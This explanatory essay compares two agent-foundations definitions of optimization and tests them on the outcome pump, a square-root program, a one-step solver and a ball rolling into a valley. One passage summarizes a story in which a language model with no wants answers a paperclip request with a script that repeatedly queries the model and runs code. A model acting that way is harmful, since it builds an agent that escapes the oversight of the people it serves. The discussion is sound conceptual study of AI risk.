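# Whether processes without agents count as optimizers: two definitions tested on the outcome pump, rolling balls, thermostats, evolution and markets

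## Two definitions of optimization

Optimization, in its usual technical sense, is the search for the best option from a set. A computer scientist writes an objective function, a rule that gives every candidate solution a number, and runs a program to find the candidate with the lowest number. An engineer who reorganizes a factory to get more output from the same materials does much the same thing with machines and people, and in both cases someone chose the goal beforehand.

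Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how goal-directed behavior arises in a physical world, uses the word more widely, including for processes whose result is no one's goal. A ball released on a hillside ends up at the bottom of the valley. Over many generations, a species of moth comes to match the bark it rests on. Buyers and sellers haggle until a market clears, meaning that the quantity on offer equals the quantity people want at the going price. Each result stands out from the many other possible ones, but nothing in the hillside, the moth population or the market aims at it.

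Whether such processes optimize depends on what the word means. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, reports in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition has won acceptance and that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. Two informal definitions compete. The target-narrowing definition comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a blog post by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this definition, a process optimizes if it concentrates probability on outcomes that rank high in some ordering and would be improbable without the process. The basin-of-attraction definition comes from *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay by the researcher Alex Flint. Under this definition, optimization occurs when a whole system tends to move from a broad set of states to a much smaller set despite perturbations, which are outside changes to the system's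 state while the process is running.

### Three ways to have no agent

In this report, a process is non-agentic if nothing represents its end state and chooses actions to reach it. Processes can be non-agentic for quite different reasons.

The ball has no controller. Gravity pulls it, the slope deflects it, and friction slows it, but nothing measures how far it is from the valley floor. Natural selection has no controller either. Individuals differ, some leave more offspring than others, and the make-up of the population shifts, but nothing compares the population with a standard.

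A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting on a dial, and switches the heater on or off. It therefore contains something that corresponds to the end state, which the ball does not. But it follows one fixed rule and has no plan. It does not predict how the room will warm up, and it cannot choose among several ways of warming it.

A market is full of agents with plans. A baker wants to sell her bread before it goes stale, and her customer wants a cheap loaf. Neither is trying to bring about the outcome in question, which is that the total supply of bread equals the total demand for it.

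An argument that settles one of these cases may be useless for another. The argument that nothing in the system wants anything applies to the ball but not to the market, whose buyers and sellers want things. Similarly, the argument that somebody built the system for this purpose works only for the thermostat, not for natural selection.

### How small a target did the process hit?

The target-narrowing definition starts from a state space, the set of all configurations a system could be in. In *Optimization*, another 2008 post, Yudkowsky uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange those atoms would give anything that drives, and an even smaller fraction would give a car as good as the Corolla. To express this as a number, he needs an ordering, which ranks states from worse to better, and a measure, which gives the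 size of any collection of states. If there are finitely many states, the measure can simply be a count.

The calculation takes the outcome that actually occurred, collects every state that ranks at least as high, and works out what share of the whole state space those states occupy. The shares soon become absurdly small. As Yudkowsky points out, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. He therefore takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal and calls the result optimization power, in bits:

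OP(x) = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good as x)

Here x is the outcome, and P is the baseline, the assumed probability distribution over outcomes without optimization.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes, in which a process reaches the second best. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so P is 2/8 = 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the fourth best 1 bit. The worst would score 0, since every outcome is at least as good. Each further bit halves the share of the baseline that is at least as good as the outcome reached, and at 20 bits that share is about one in a million.

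Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows any default distribution instead, such as the probabilities that would hold if nobody acted. The choice of distribution can change the score greatly, even when the outcome and the ordering stay the same. Reaching the second best of the eight outcomes scores 1 bit if the default probability of doing at least that well is 1/2, and 10 bits if it is 1/1,024.

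A small score may also be due to luck. Drawing one of the eight outcomes at random, with no optimization, gives an average optimization power of about 1.09 bits. A process has to beat that average repeatedly, or by a wide margin, before its score is evidence of anything beyond chance.

The ordering matters as much as the baseline. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, ranks the eight possible results of three coin tosses by the number of heads. Three heads scores 3 bits. Any result with exactly two heads scores 1 bit, because half of the eight results have two heads or more. The ordering may contain ties, but it must cover every pair of states and have no cycles. If a different ordering puts heads-tails-heads alone at the top, that result scores 3 bits instead of 1.

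Sources differ on whether the ordering must belong to an agent. Flint reads it as an agent's preferences, and most of the language in *Measuring Optimization Power* is about minds. But that post also refers to the ordering of an agent "or optimization process", and in *Optimization* Yudkowsky writes of a "mind or mindlike process" whose ordering may be implicit. He includes natural selection among these processes. Altair says more explicitly that the definition doesn't require an agent to represent the ordering in its mind, though that is a useful special case. On this reading, the formula applies to the ball as readily as to a person, because we can rank the ball's positions by how low they are, choose a baseline, and calculate a number.

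An ordering also fixes which changes count. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch will determine whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows whether it is set to 1 or 0. Someone forces it to 1, which is one bit of optimization. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy, or disorder, does not fall, so one bit of entropy has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The universe is physically no more orderly than before, but it has improved relative to an ordering that ranks the switch's positions and ignores the photon.

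The formula ignores the number of trials and the time taken, as readers complained beneath both of the 2008 posts. One of them remarked that the "best" algorithm would then usually be exhaustive search, which tries everything. Yudkowsky accounts for resources separately in *Optimization*, where he proposes measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Natural selection can then have enormous optimization power and still be, as he puts it, "stupid by human standards".

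### Two conditions on calling something an optimizer

Any outcome can score well if the ordering can be chosen freely. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and then ranks the exact sequence that came up above all others, that outcome has a baseline probability of about one in a billion and an optimization power of 30 bits. Yudkowsky raises this case himself. It is unclear how anyone could know that no mind wanted the coin to produce that sequence.

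He answers with the Minimum Message Length principle, a version of Occam's razor that favors the hypothesis that lets you send both the hypothesis and the data in the shortest message. Suppose you tell a friend what a process favors and how powerful it is. Calling the process an optimizer is justified if your friend can then describe later events more briefly, and the saving is greater than the length of what you told them. The jumbled sequence fails this test because stating the supposed preference takes 30 bits, as many as sending the sequence itself, and doesn't help predict the next toss.

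By contrast, a spectator at a chess game against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could have predicted with some confidence that Deep Blue would win, but not its individual moves. A short statement about the goal is enough to predict a narrow class of final positions, but no comparably short statement about the moves is.

Besides compression, Yudkowsky requires that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. Suppose a coin always comes up heads. Thirty heads in a row score 30 bits under an ordering that favors heads, and "the coin wants to come up heads" compresses the record very well, but "the coin always comes up heads" compresses it just as well without mentioning wanting. He says the optimization description is better when disturbances to a system keep us from predicting its intermediate steps but we can still predict a narrow final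 outcome. This is close to the central idea of Flint's definition, which came twelve years later.

Both conditions are about the person describing the system. Yudkowsky says that the test is more epistemic than physical, and that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without mentioning what the person wants. The formula and the conditions can therefore give different results. For example, the always-heads coin scores high on the formula but does not meet both conditions. Anyone who asks whether a ball or a market is an optimizer on Yudkowsky's definition has to specify whether they mean the formula alone or the formula plus the two conditions.

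A participant in the discussion beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises a related objection: someone who knew everything would never be surprised, so for that person nothing would ever be an optimizer. The reply in the same thread is that the surprise is hypothetical. The baseline is the probability you would assign if you believed that no optimization process was present, whatever you actually believe. This is a fair answer, but it depends on a baseline that can be difficult to define. "What would have happened otherwise" is fairly clear for a person who might have stayed in bed, but much less clear for a valley.

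A high score is also not necessarily evidence of an optimizer. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a case where we know in advance that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 times. To draw a conclusion from an improbable outcome, we also need to know how probable it would be if an optimizer were at work.

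### A system that gets back on track

Flint begins with a program that computes the square root of two by minimizing the objective function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2 and positive elsewhere near that point. The program starts with a guess of 1.0, then repeatedly calculates the slope of the function at the current estimate, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts one thousandth of that slope from the estimate. At 1.0 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The estimate rises more slowly as the slope flattens, and the program stops when the slope is almost zero. By then the estimate is within a billionth of 1.41421356.

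Suppose someone pauses the program halfway with a debugger and changes the estimate to 3. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and later steps bring it down to the same answer as before. Very little software recovers like this. If you overwrite a variable in a web server while it is handling a request, the server will probably crash or return a wrong result.

Flint generalizes from the program to what he calls an optimizing system, which has three parts:

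1. There is a large set of starting states, the basin. In the program these are the states in which the estimate holds any of a wide range of numbers.
2. From anywhere in the basin the system tends to evolve toward a much smaller target set. Here that is the state in which the estimate holds the square root of two.
3. The tendency, toward the same target set, survives perturbations. Here the perturbation is the overwriting of the estimate.

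Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can represent, but the program he prints has a smaller one. If someone changes the estimate to −1, the program converges on minus the square root of two, where the objective function is also zero. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once with the wrong answer. At 100 the slope is so steep that the next estimate is about −3,899, and every later step overshoots further. The starting points that reliably lead to the right answer are roughly the positive numbers up to 15. These failures don't undermine the definition, because Flint insists that every basin has an outer edge, but they show that finding a basin's limits takes some work even for a program of a few lines.

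His unit of analysis is always the whole system. For the program, that means the physical computer together with the code running on it, and he warns against treating the number x as something optimized by a separate thing. Another example is a sealed chamber containing builders, food, materials and a blueprint. Left alone, the contents evolve toward an arrangement that includes a finished house. If someone removes a wall, the builders replace it the next day. The chamber contains agents, but the three-part test doesn't mention them and depends only on where the chamber's contents tend to go.

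Many systems are not optimizing systems by Flint's definition, including a billiard table and a satellite in orbit. If someone moves one ball while the others are still rolling, the balls come to rest in different positions. A satellite that is pushed enters a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one.

He names two differences between his definition and Yudkowsky's. His does not require dividing a system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, and it identifies optimization by recovery from disturbance rather than by the improbability of the result. Suppose a billiard shot happens to leave the balls in a perfectly straight line. If the ordering ranks straight lines highest, that outcome scores many bits under Yudkowsky's definition. But nudging a ball during the shot would have ruined the line, so no basin leads to it. Conversely, a system can score close to zero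 bits however well it recovers from disturbances. This happens when the baseline already accounts for the mechanism that brings the system to its target, because arrival there is then expected.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Optimizing systems vary in strength and can have very different internal structures. Flint proposes three measures for comparing them.

Robustness is how many aspects of a system's state one can disturb, and how severely, before the system no longer heads for the target set. A self-driving car may cope with being moved to a different place on the road, but probably not with changes to the memory that holds its driving software. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and considers a system a stronger optimizer if it withstands more kinds of interference.

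Duality is the extent to which the part of a system that does the optimizing can be separated from the part it works on. A robot moving a vase across a room is a highly dualistic system. The vase can start almost anywhere, but a small fault in the robot stops the process. Flint's example at the other extreme is a tree, which grows toward its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, yet has no separate part that does the optimizing. The DNA is not such a part, because every cell has its own copy, and a strand of DNA does nothing without the cell around it and the roots and leaves that supply the cell. Natural selection is not the optimizer either, because it explains where trees come from but does not drive the growth of an individual tree.

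The third measure, retargetability, concerns whether a very small change to a system can make it converge, just as robustly, on a different target set. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells can make it take the same vase to a different spot. No change that small will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley. The tree falls somewhere between them, because giving it leaves of another shape would require editing the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

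*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) proposes exact definitions for two of these measures. The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that live or die at each step by a fixed rule. The definitions use a pattern of live cells, a property that a state of the board may have, and a set of contexts, which are surroundings where the pattern can be placed. The pattern is robust for that property within that set if, in every context, the board eventually reaches a state with the property. For example, an "eater" is a pattern that destroys small traveling patterns called gliders when they run into it. If it is surrounded by gliders that are all heading toward it, the board always ends up with the eater alone. The basin is the largest set of contexts within which a pattern is robust for a given property.

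Under the same approach, a pattern is retargetable if, for each of several possible goals, a small change yields a pattern that is robust for that goal. One of the essay's examples is a pattern that implements a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine computes one fixed function, each possible goal is a particular output on the tape, and changing the input changes which output appears. The example also suggests that there may be a trade-off between retargetability and robustness. If a small change to the input redirects the machine, then any surroundings that alter the input in that way will also redirect it, so it is not robust in those surroundings. The essay leaves open whether this trade-off holds in general and how to measure the size of a change or of a target. Without such measures, degrees of robustness and retargetability cannot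 be compared exactly.

### Is the perturbation clause redundant?

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, objected to the third part of the definition, the clause about perturbations, in a review posted beneath Flint's essay. She argued that the clause adds nothing, because a system that remains inside the basin after a perturbation must still tend toward the target set. Without the clause, the definition describes an attractor, a set of states toward which a system tends to evolve from a wide variety of starting points. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how states change over time under fixed rules.

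The square-root program illustrates this reasoning. Its next estimate depends only on its current one, so overwriting the estimate with 3 in the middle of a run has the same effect as starting a new run at 3. If 3 is in the basin, the second part of the definition already guarantees the result. Flint concedes much of this. He says his concept is very close to that of a dynamical system with attractors. In discussing the bottle cap, a problem case from the researcher Daniel Filan, he describes the failure to recover from a perturbation as a restatement of the fact that the basin is no larger than the target set.

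*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* uses the same reduction. Its definition of robustness treats a disturbance as part of the initial surroundings, for example a glider on course to hit the pattern after a certain number of steps, and has no separate clause for interference during a run. The essay acknowledges that this leaves out changes someone makes to the board from outside after the run begins. A reply in the comments suggests that some of those changes probably have no equivalent inside the game.

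Kosoy is right when there is a single disturbance and the state space includes everything it affects. The clause still matters when either condition fails, for example when disturbances recur. If somebody resets the square-root program's estimate to 3 after every hundred steps, each reset lands well inside the basin, but the estimate falls only to about 1.5 before the next reset and never settles. Whether a system reaches its target despite perturbations depends on how quickly it recovers compared with how often it is disturbed, and being in the basin doesn't determine that.

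Disturbances can also affect things the state space leaves out. A state space for the ball might list only its position and velocity. Flint points out that if the ball turned into a cube, it would not go on rolling to the bottom. This state space cannot represent that change, so the basin can neither include nor exclude it. Because of the perturbation clause, anyone applying the definition has to say which kinds of interference they mean, and enlarge the state space if it cannot represent them.

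### Four questions for every case

Applied to a particular process, the two definitions come down to a handful of choices, and a verdict means little until someone has stated them:

1. Which state space describes the system?
2. Which baseline and which ordering go into the formula for optimization power?
3. Which basin and which target set does the system have?
4. Which perturbations does it correct, and which does it not?

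The optimization power of the square-root program depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the state space is the possible values of the estimate, ranked by how close they are to the square root of two. If the baseline spreads probability evenly between 0 and 15, a final estimate within a billionth of the right answer has an optimization power of about 33 bits. If the baseline is instead the forecast of someone who has read the code, the same estimate was almost certain, so its optimization power is close to zero. The choice of baseline does not affect the basin, which is roughly the positive numbers up to 15, or the target set, which is a tiny interval around 1.41421356. The program corrects changes to the estimate within the basin, but not changes to its code.

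## The outcome pump, which narrows outcomes without an agent

The outcome pump is an imaginary device that brings about improbable outcomes without making plans. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes it as a gadget with a small time machine inside. The user specifies an outcome, and if something else happens, the machine sends time back to the start. If the user connects the pump's sensors to a coin, specifies heads and tosses the coin, it will land heads. The pump is not sentient. It has scanners and pattern-matching software to recognize the specified outcome, but it cannot work out how to reach it.

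In the essay's main example, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The user sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the building's center. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air. A human rescuer would never have considered blowing up the building. The pump made a reset less likely in any history where she ended up far away, without considering or comparing the ways she could get there.

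In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly how long a complete description of them would have to be. He did not write it to test definitions of optimization, and the story leaves out some details that such a test needs.

### What resets do to probabilities

Call each attempt, from the starting time to the sensor's reading, a run. Let P(x) be the probability of outcome x with the pump switched off, and r(x) the probability that time resets after x. A run then ends in x without a reset with probability P(x)(1 − r(x)). If time does reset, the next run draws from the same distribution as before, so the outcomes that survive always do so in the same proportions. The probability that x is the final outcome is therefore

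Q(x) = P(x)(1 − r(x)) / Σ P(y)(1 − r(y))

where the sum covers every possible outcome y.

Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. When a distribution is hard to draw from directly, they draw a candidate from an easier one, accept it with a probability that depends on the candidate, and otherwise discard it and draw again. In Yudkowsky's story, physicists say the discarded runs never happen, because a future containing a reset is inconsistent. The formula still holds, since Q(x) is also the probability of x given that no reset occurs.

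In Yudkowsky's coin example, the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails. The chance of landing heads without a reset is 0.5 × 0.01, and the chance of landing tails without one is 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds go from even to 99:1 in favor of tails.

His other example is a machine that pays out unpredictable sums of money. The reset probability is 99.999999% for a payout of $10 and 99.99999% for $100, so the chance of escaping a reset is one in 100 million for $10 and one in 10 million for $100. If the machine ordinarily pays both sums equally often, the pump makes $100 ten times as likely as $10. If it ordinarily pays $10 a thousand times as often as $100, $10 remains a hundred times as likely even with the pump running. The pump weights each outcome's ordinary probability by its chance of escaping a reset, so the highest sums become the most likely only if that chance rises faster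 than the ordinary probability falls.

Reset probabilities of 90% and 0% would give the same 10:1 weighting with far fewer resets. But a payout that never causes a reset has the largest possible weight, so the pump could not favor $1,000 over $100. In Yudkowsky's version, the chance of escaping a reset is one in a billion for each dollar. If that pattern continues, larger payouts get more weight all the way up to $1 billion, so the user does not need to know in advance how much the machine can pay.

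If a pump always resets unless all twenty coins on a tray land heads, every other outcome has a weight of zero, so the pump produces twenty heads with certainty. The baseline probability of twenty heads is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If the ordering ranks twenty heads above every other outcome, the result has an optimization power of −log₂ 2⁻²⁰ = 20 bits.

The formula's usual difficulties are mild here. The baseline is what would happen with the pump switched off, which is easy to state. The ordering comes from the pump's settings, which the user fixed before tossing the coins, so nobody chose it afterward to fit the result.

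Under Yudkowsky's two further conditions, it is less clear whether the pump counts as an optimizer. The pump passes the compression test, because knowing what it favors saves 20 bits on each use. But the rule "time resets unless all the coins are heads" predicts just as much without mentioning a goal, so someone who knows how the pump works may not need to call it an optimizer. Someone who doesn't know might find the word useful in a case like the burning building, where the final distance is much easier to predict than the gas main explosion.

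### When the machine breaks

Yudkowsky limits the pump's power. If the user specifies an outcome that is too improbable, the time machine breaks down before that outcome happens. He gives no failure rate, so the following model is only an illustration.

Suppose that in each run the target occurs with probability p, the machine breaks with probability f, and otherwise time resets. The target may occur in the first run, or in the second after one reset, and so on. Adding up these possibilities gives

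p + (1 − p − f)p + (1 − p − f)²p + … = p/(p + f)

Let f be 10⁻⁹, or one breakdown in a billion runs. For twenty heads, the baseline probability p is about 10⁻⁶, and the pump succeeds about 99.9% of the time. If p is 10⁻⁹, it succeeds half the time. If p is 10⁻¹², roughly the chance that forty coins all land heads, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time. This pump is therefore reliable up to somewhat less than 30 bits and close to useless at 40.

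In the forty-coin case, the user will almost certainly end up with a broken pump and an ordinary tray of heads and tails. A broken pump cannot reset time, so a breakdown survives for the same reason the target does, even though no part of the device aims at breaking down.

### Does anything move toward the target?

Within a run, nothing pushes a coin toward heads. Across resets, the process is a random search that stops when it succeeds. After a million failures, the next run is no more likely to succeed than the first. By contrast, each step of the square-root program brings its estimate closer to the answer.

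The pump still copes with many disturbances. Suppose the sensor reads a single coin at noon. If someone tosses the coin again at 11:59, the pump selects among the results of the new toss, and the coin still shows heads at noon. If someone turns the coin over at 12:01, it stays tails, because the pump has finished. The square-root program also stops correcting changes once it finishes, so this alone doesn't disqualify the pump. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint considers judging a system only up to some time T, since every physical system eventually decays. If T is noon, the change at 12:01 doesn't count. By contrast, the homeostat, a machine built by the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, searches at random for a stable setting and resumes the search whenever something upsets it.

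The pump can overcome a disturbance before noon only if the target is still reachable. If someone swaps the coin for a trick one that lands heads once in a thousand tosses, the pump still succeeds 99.9999% of the time at the failure rate above. If someone glues the coin to the table with tails showing, and the glue gives way only once in a trillion runs, the pump will almost certainly break before the coin comes loose.

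When a process takes several steps, the histories that survive the pump's resets can look like movement toward a target. Suppose a marker starts at 0 and moves up one place for each head and down one for each tail. The pump resets unless the marker is at +2 after four tosses, which takes three heads and one tail. If the first toss is heads, the marker stands at +1 and two of the remaining three tosses must be heads, so the next toss is heads with probability 2/3. If someone then moves the marker down to −1, only three heads in a row will bring it to +2, so the next toss is certain to be heads. To an onlooker, something would seem to be pulling the marker toward +2, and pulling harder when the marker is moved away, even though no force acts on any of the coins.

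The pump can also make a disturbance less likely to happen. Reaching +2 from −1 is a third as likely as reaching it from +1, so fewer surviving histories contain the disturbance. Yudkowsky's pump similarly makes the user less likely to press its Emergency Regret Button, because a history where he presses it is almost certain to be reset. In Yudkowsky's story, a burning beam kills the user before he can press the button.

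Whether the pump meets the basin-of-attraction definition depends on what it means to evolve toward a target set. The pump qualifies until the sensor takes its reading if the system only has to end up in the set from many starting states, despite disturbances, but not if forces within the system have to bring it closer step by step. Flint's definition includes no measure of distance to the target, so it doesn't settle the question. He says he is considering systems that evolve naturally under physical laws. Each run of the pump obeys those laws, but the resets correspond to no known physics.

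The pump is also very retargetable. Changing one setting from heads to tails gives it a different target, which it reaches just as reliably. Flint suggests that if small changes can redirect a system without making it less robust, this may point to something similar to an agent. The pump shows that being retargetable in this way is not sufficient, because its settings represent an end state but nothing in it chooses actions to reach that state.

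### A solver that needs only one step

Some ordinary programs also reach an answer without gradually approaching it, as the researcher John Wentworth objected in a comment on Flint's essay. His example is a program that minimizes a convex function, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl, by deriving a formula for the slope and solving algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. Given x² − 6x + 10, the program finds the slope 2x − 6 and returns x = 3, without ever making a first guess to improve.

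Wentworth thinks this is clearly optimization and blames the definition's dependence on time. The definition needs an initial state and a final state in the same state space, but the problem of finding the lowest point of a function does not involve time.

Flint asks why dependence on time should be an objection and points out that apparently direct methods often contain iterative ones. The quadratic formula, for example, requires a square root, which computers usually find by successive approximation. Wentworth answers that such a routine solves only a subproblem and that the program as a whole still computes its answer directly. Flint's observation is true of much practical software, but it does not defend the definition in every case, since finding where x² − 6x + 10 is smallest requires only halving 6.

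Another reply follows from Flint's rule that the system must include the physical computer. Before the program runs, the memory cell reserved for the answer could hold any number, and afterward it holds 3. The computer has therefore gone from many possible states to a much smaller set, even though the program never guessed. The solver's main shortcoming is that it can't recover from errors introduced while it runs. Overwriting the answer cell before the program writes to it doesn't change the result, but if someone changes the stored 6 to 10 during the calculation, the program returns 5. The square-root program would correct a similar change to its estimate.

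Wentworth's solver and the pump therefore fall short of Flint's definition in different ways. The solver goes directly to its answer but is easily disrupted. The pump withstands any disturbance that leaves the target reasonably probable, but nothing moves the coin toward heads during a single toss. Both score well on the target-narrowing definition, provided the solver's baseline is something like a random number in the answer cell.

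### Learning what happened is not steering

Probability can concentrate on a narrow set of outcomes without anything influencing them. Suppose someone in another room tosses twenty coins, and a reliable witness tells you that they all landed heads. Your probability for that result goes from about one in a million to near certainty. The coins had already landed, so the report changed only your beliefs.

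The arithmetic can be the same as the pump's. If a detector beeps 1% of the time when a coin lands heads and 99% of the time when it lands tails, a beep makes the odds 99:1 in favor of tails. The pump produced the same odds with its reset probabilities of 99% and 1%. The formula for Q(x) is an instance of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

Unlike the detector, the pump changes how many coins land tails. In 1,000 tosses, about 500 coins land tails whether or not the detector is in the room. The detector beeps about 500 times, and about 495 of those beeps are for tails. With the pump, about 990 of 1,000 coins land tails, and removing it brings the number back to about 500.

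The target-narrowing definition can make this distinction because it requires the outcome to be improbable without the process. This requirement works only if the probabilities describe how often things happen. If they described only an observer's confidence, reading a newspaper would count as optimization.

Discarding failures does not steer outcomes either, unless it means that the failures never happen. Suppose a million people each toss twenty coins, and an assistant destroys every record that does not show twenty heads. The surviving records show only successes, but twenty heads is no more common than before. This objection does not apply to Yudkowsky's pump because he stipulates that futures with resets never occur. If the failed runs still existed somewhere, the pump would be much more like the assistant.

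### How much can an imaginary device prove?

If the target-narrowing formula alone defines optimization, then optimization does not by definition require an agent, because the pump scores 20 bits and makes no plans. An imaginary device is enough to establish this point about the definition, but whether any real process could narrow outcomes as much without an agent remains open.

For some targets the time machine isn't necessary. Suppose a motor shakes a box of twenty coins every ten seconds and stops when a sensor detects that all of them are heads up. This takes about 121 days on average. The shaker does no planning, and its result scores 20 bits if the baseline is a single shake. With forty coins, the average wait would be about 350,000 years. The pump's great advantage is that its retries take no time and leave no trace. It can also retry events that happen only once, such as a fire.

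Although a user normally chooses the pump's target, the user plays no part in how the coins land. If a cat walked across the controls and happened to specify twenty heads, the pump would still produce twenty heads.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) separates agency from optimization in a story about a language model, a program that predicts text. The model has no wants and no long-term plans. When a user asks it for a better way to get lots of paperclips, it replies with a short script that would repeatedly ask the model for ideas and run code to carry them out. Veedrac argues that the danger comes from the quality of the model's answers, and that an agent is just an effective tool for putting them into practice. Veedrac describes this as largely the same intuition as Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, except that the search through possible futures took place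 during training, not when the model answers.

The story supports the idea that something that is not an agent can produce a very effective answer. It is weaker evidence that such an answer can change the world without an agent. Veedrac says the script is itself an agent, with a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. Veedrac also expects powerful systems to rely on agents because agents work so well.

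One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argued that agency and optimization power are not independent under any reasonable definition of the two terms. The commenter said that people have to think while they carry out a plan as well as beforehand, so planning cannot be neatly separated from acting. Veedrac replied that coming up with a good next action at each point is still different from being the agent that carries it out.

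This problem never arises for the pump, because its resets erase every failed run. A real process cannot undo its failures, so to reach an improbable target without an agent, it needs some substitute for the resets, such as a very large number of attempts or a force that pushes every attempt in the same direction.

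## A ball rolling into a valley

A ball released in a valley ends up in nearly the same place every time because the same forces act on it, so it needs no resets or long series of attempts. *Dynamics*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, gives a ball traveling downhill through a hilly landscape as the standard analogy for an attractor. Flint's definition is so close to that of an attractor that it almost has to include the ball. Yudkowsky's definition includes or excludes the ball depending on the baseline.

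### Why the ball ends up at the bottom

Let x be the ball's horizontal position, m its mass, and V(x) its potential energy, which is greater where the ground is higher. Newton's second law then gives

m x″ = −V′(x) − c x′

Here x′ is the ball's velocity, also written v, and x″ is its acceleration. The term −V′(x) is the downhill push of gravity, which is stronger on steeper ground. The term −c x′ is friction, which opposes the motion and grows with speed. The constant c sets the strength of the friction. The equation treats the ball as a point moving along a line, which is close enough for a shallow valley.

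The ball's total energy is E = ½mv² + V(x), the energy of its motion plus the energy of its height. It changes at the rate

dE/dt = m v v′ + V′(x) v = v(−V′(x) − c v) + V′(x) v = −c v²

The gravity terms cancel because the ball gains as much kinetic energy from gravity on the way down as it loses in potential energy. Only the friction term, −cv², remains, and it is never positive. The energy therefore falls whenever the ball is moving and holds steady only at the instant the ball stops to turn around.

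Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises along a system's path a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They can often use such a function to prove where the system ends up without solving its equation of motion.

Suppose the valley has only one flat point, the lowest, and the ball starts with too little energy to get over the rim. It can never leave, since its energy never rises. Its energy also can't level off above the minimum, which is the energy of a ball resting at the lowest point. To show this, we choose any energy level slightly above the minimum. A ball with at least that much energy is either moving or on a slope and about to move, so it will lose some energy over the next second. The possible states form a closed and bounded set, so there is a smallest positive amount it can lose. Since it loses at least that amount every second, it must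 drop below the chosen level in a finite time. This holds for any level above the minimum, so the ball approaches the lowest point and its speed approaches zero.

If the valley has several dips, the ball settles in one of them, not necessarily the deepest. It could also come to rest on top of a hump between two dips, but only from very specific starting states, and the slightest nudge would then send it down.

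Suppose the valley is 10 meters wide and about 32 centimeters deep, the ball has a mass of 1 kilogram, V(x) = x²/8 joules, and c is 0.2 newtons for each meter per second of speed. A ball released at the rim rolls across the valley and back about every 13 seconds, and the width of its swing halves about every seven seconds. After about 70 seconds, it stays within half a centimeter of the lowest point. It never stops completely in this model. On real ground it would stop, but perhaps slightly to one side of the lowest point, where the slope is too gentle to set it moving again. For both reasons, the target set should be a small interval instead of a single point.

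On each swing, the ball climbs the far slope before it comes back. If an ordering ranks lower positions as better, the ball's path repeatedly gets worse and then better. If it ranks lower total energy as better, the path never gets worse. Dovetail's page *Optimization* uses "optimizing system" for a system whose path goes up a given ordering of states, so the ball is an optimizing system with respect to energy but not height.

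### What happens without friction

Setting c to zero leaves the valley and gravity unchanged, but dE/dt is now zero, so the ball keeps all its energy. If released 5 meters from the center, it swings out to 5 meters on each side forever, and if released at 3 meters, it swings out to 3. If a nudge moves it from the smaller swing to the larger one, it stays on the larger one. It passes through the lowest point, where it moves fastest, twice in every cycle.

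A frictionless ball has no attractor. It can stay within a set of states, such as all swings of up to 3 meters, but a ball that starts outside that set never enters it. The frictionless ball therefore fails Flint's definition, although gravity still pulls it toward the lowest point. The ball settles only if friction turns its energy into heat in the ground and the air. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, which classifies optimization by agents, lists dumping waste heat into the environment as one of three ways to converge to an attractor without breaking the second law of thermodynamics. The ball releases heat in the same way without an agent.

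Friction without the valley is not enough either, because on level ground it would stop the ball wherever the ball ran out of speed. Gravity and the shape of the ground determine where the ball comes to rest, and friction lets it stay there.

### Adding a robot

Flint counts the ball as an optimizing system, though a weak one. The basin is every position in the valley, and the target set is the lowest point, or all the local low points if there are several. The ball recovers from changes to its position and velocity but not from a change of shape, as his example of the cube shows.

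If someone kicks the resting ball at up to 2.5 meters per second, it has too little energy to reach the rim, so the proof guarantees its return. Friction also takes energy from the ball on its way up, so it actually returns from kicks of up to about 3.3 meters per second. The proof therefore covers only part of the basin.

The ball returns to the lowest point after a sudden large displacement, but not while a small, steady force acts on it. If a steady wind pushes with a quarter of a newton, the ball comes to rest 1 meter from the lowest point and stays there for as long as the wind blows. A push above 1.25 newtons exceeds the pull of gravity everywhere in the valley and drives the ball out.

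In *The ground of optimization*, Flint then adds an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball alone, but the robot would carry the ball over it, so Flint concludes that the system with the robot is more robust. He imagines a sequence of systems from the ball alone to the ball with the robot, and sees no sharp line between systems that optimize and systems that don't, only "a continuous gradient of increasing robustness to perturbations".

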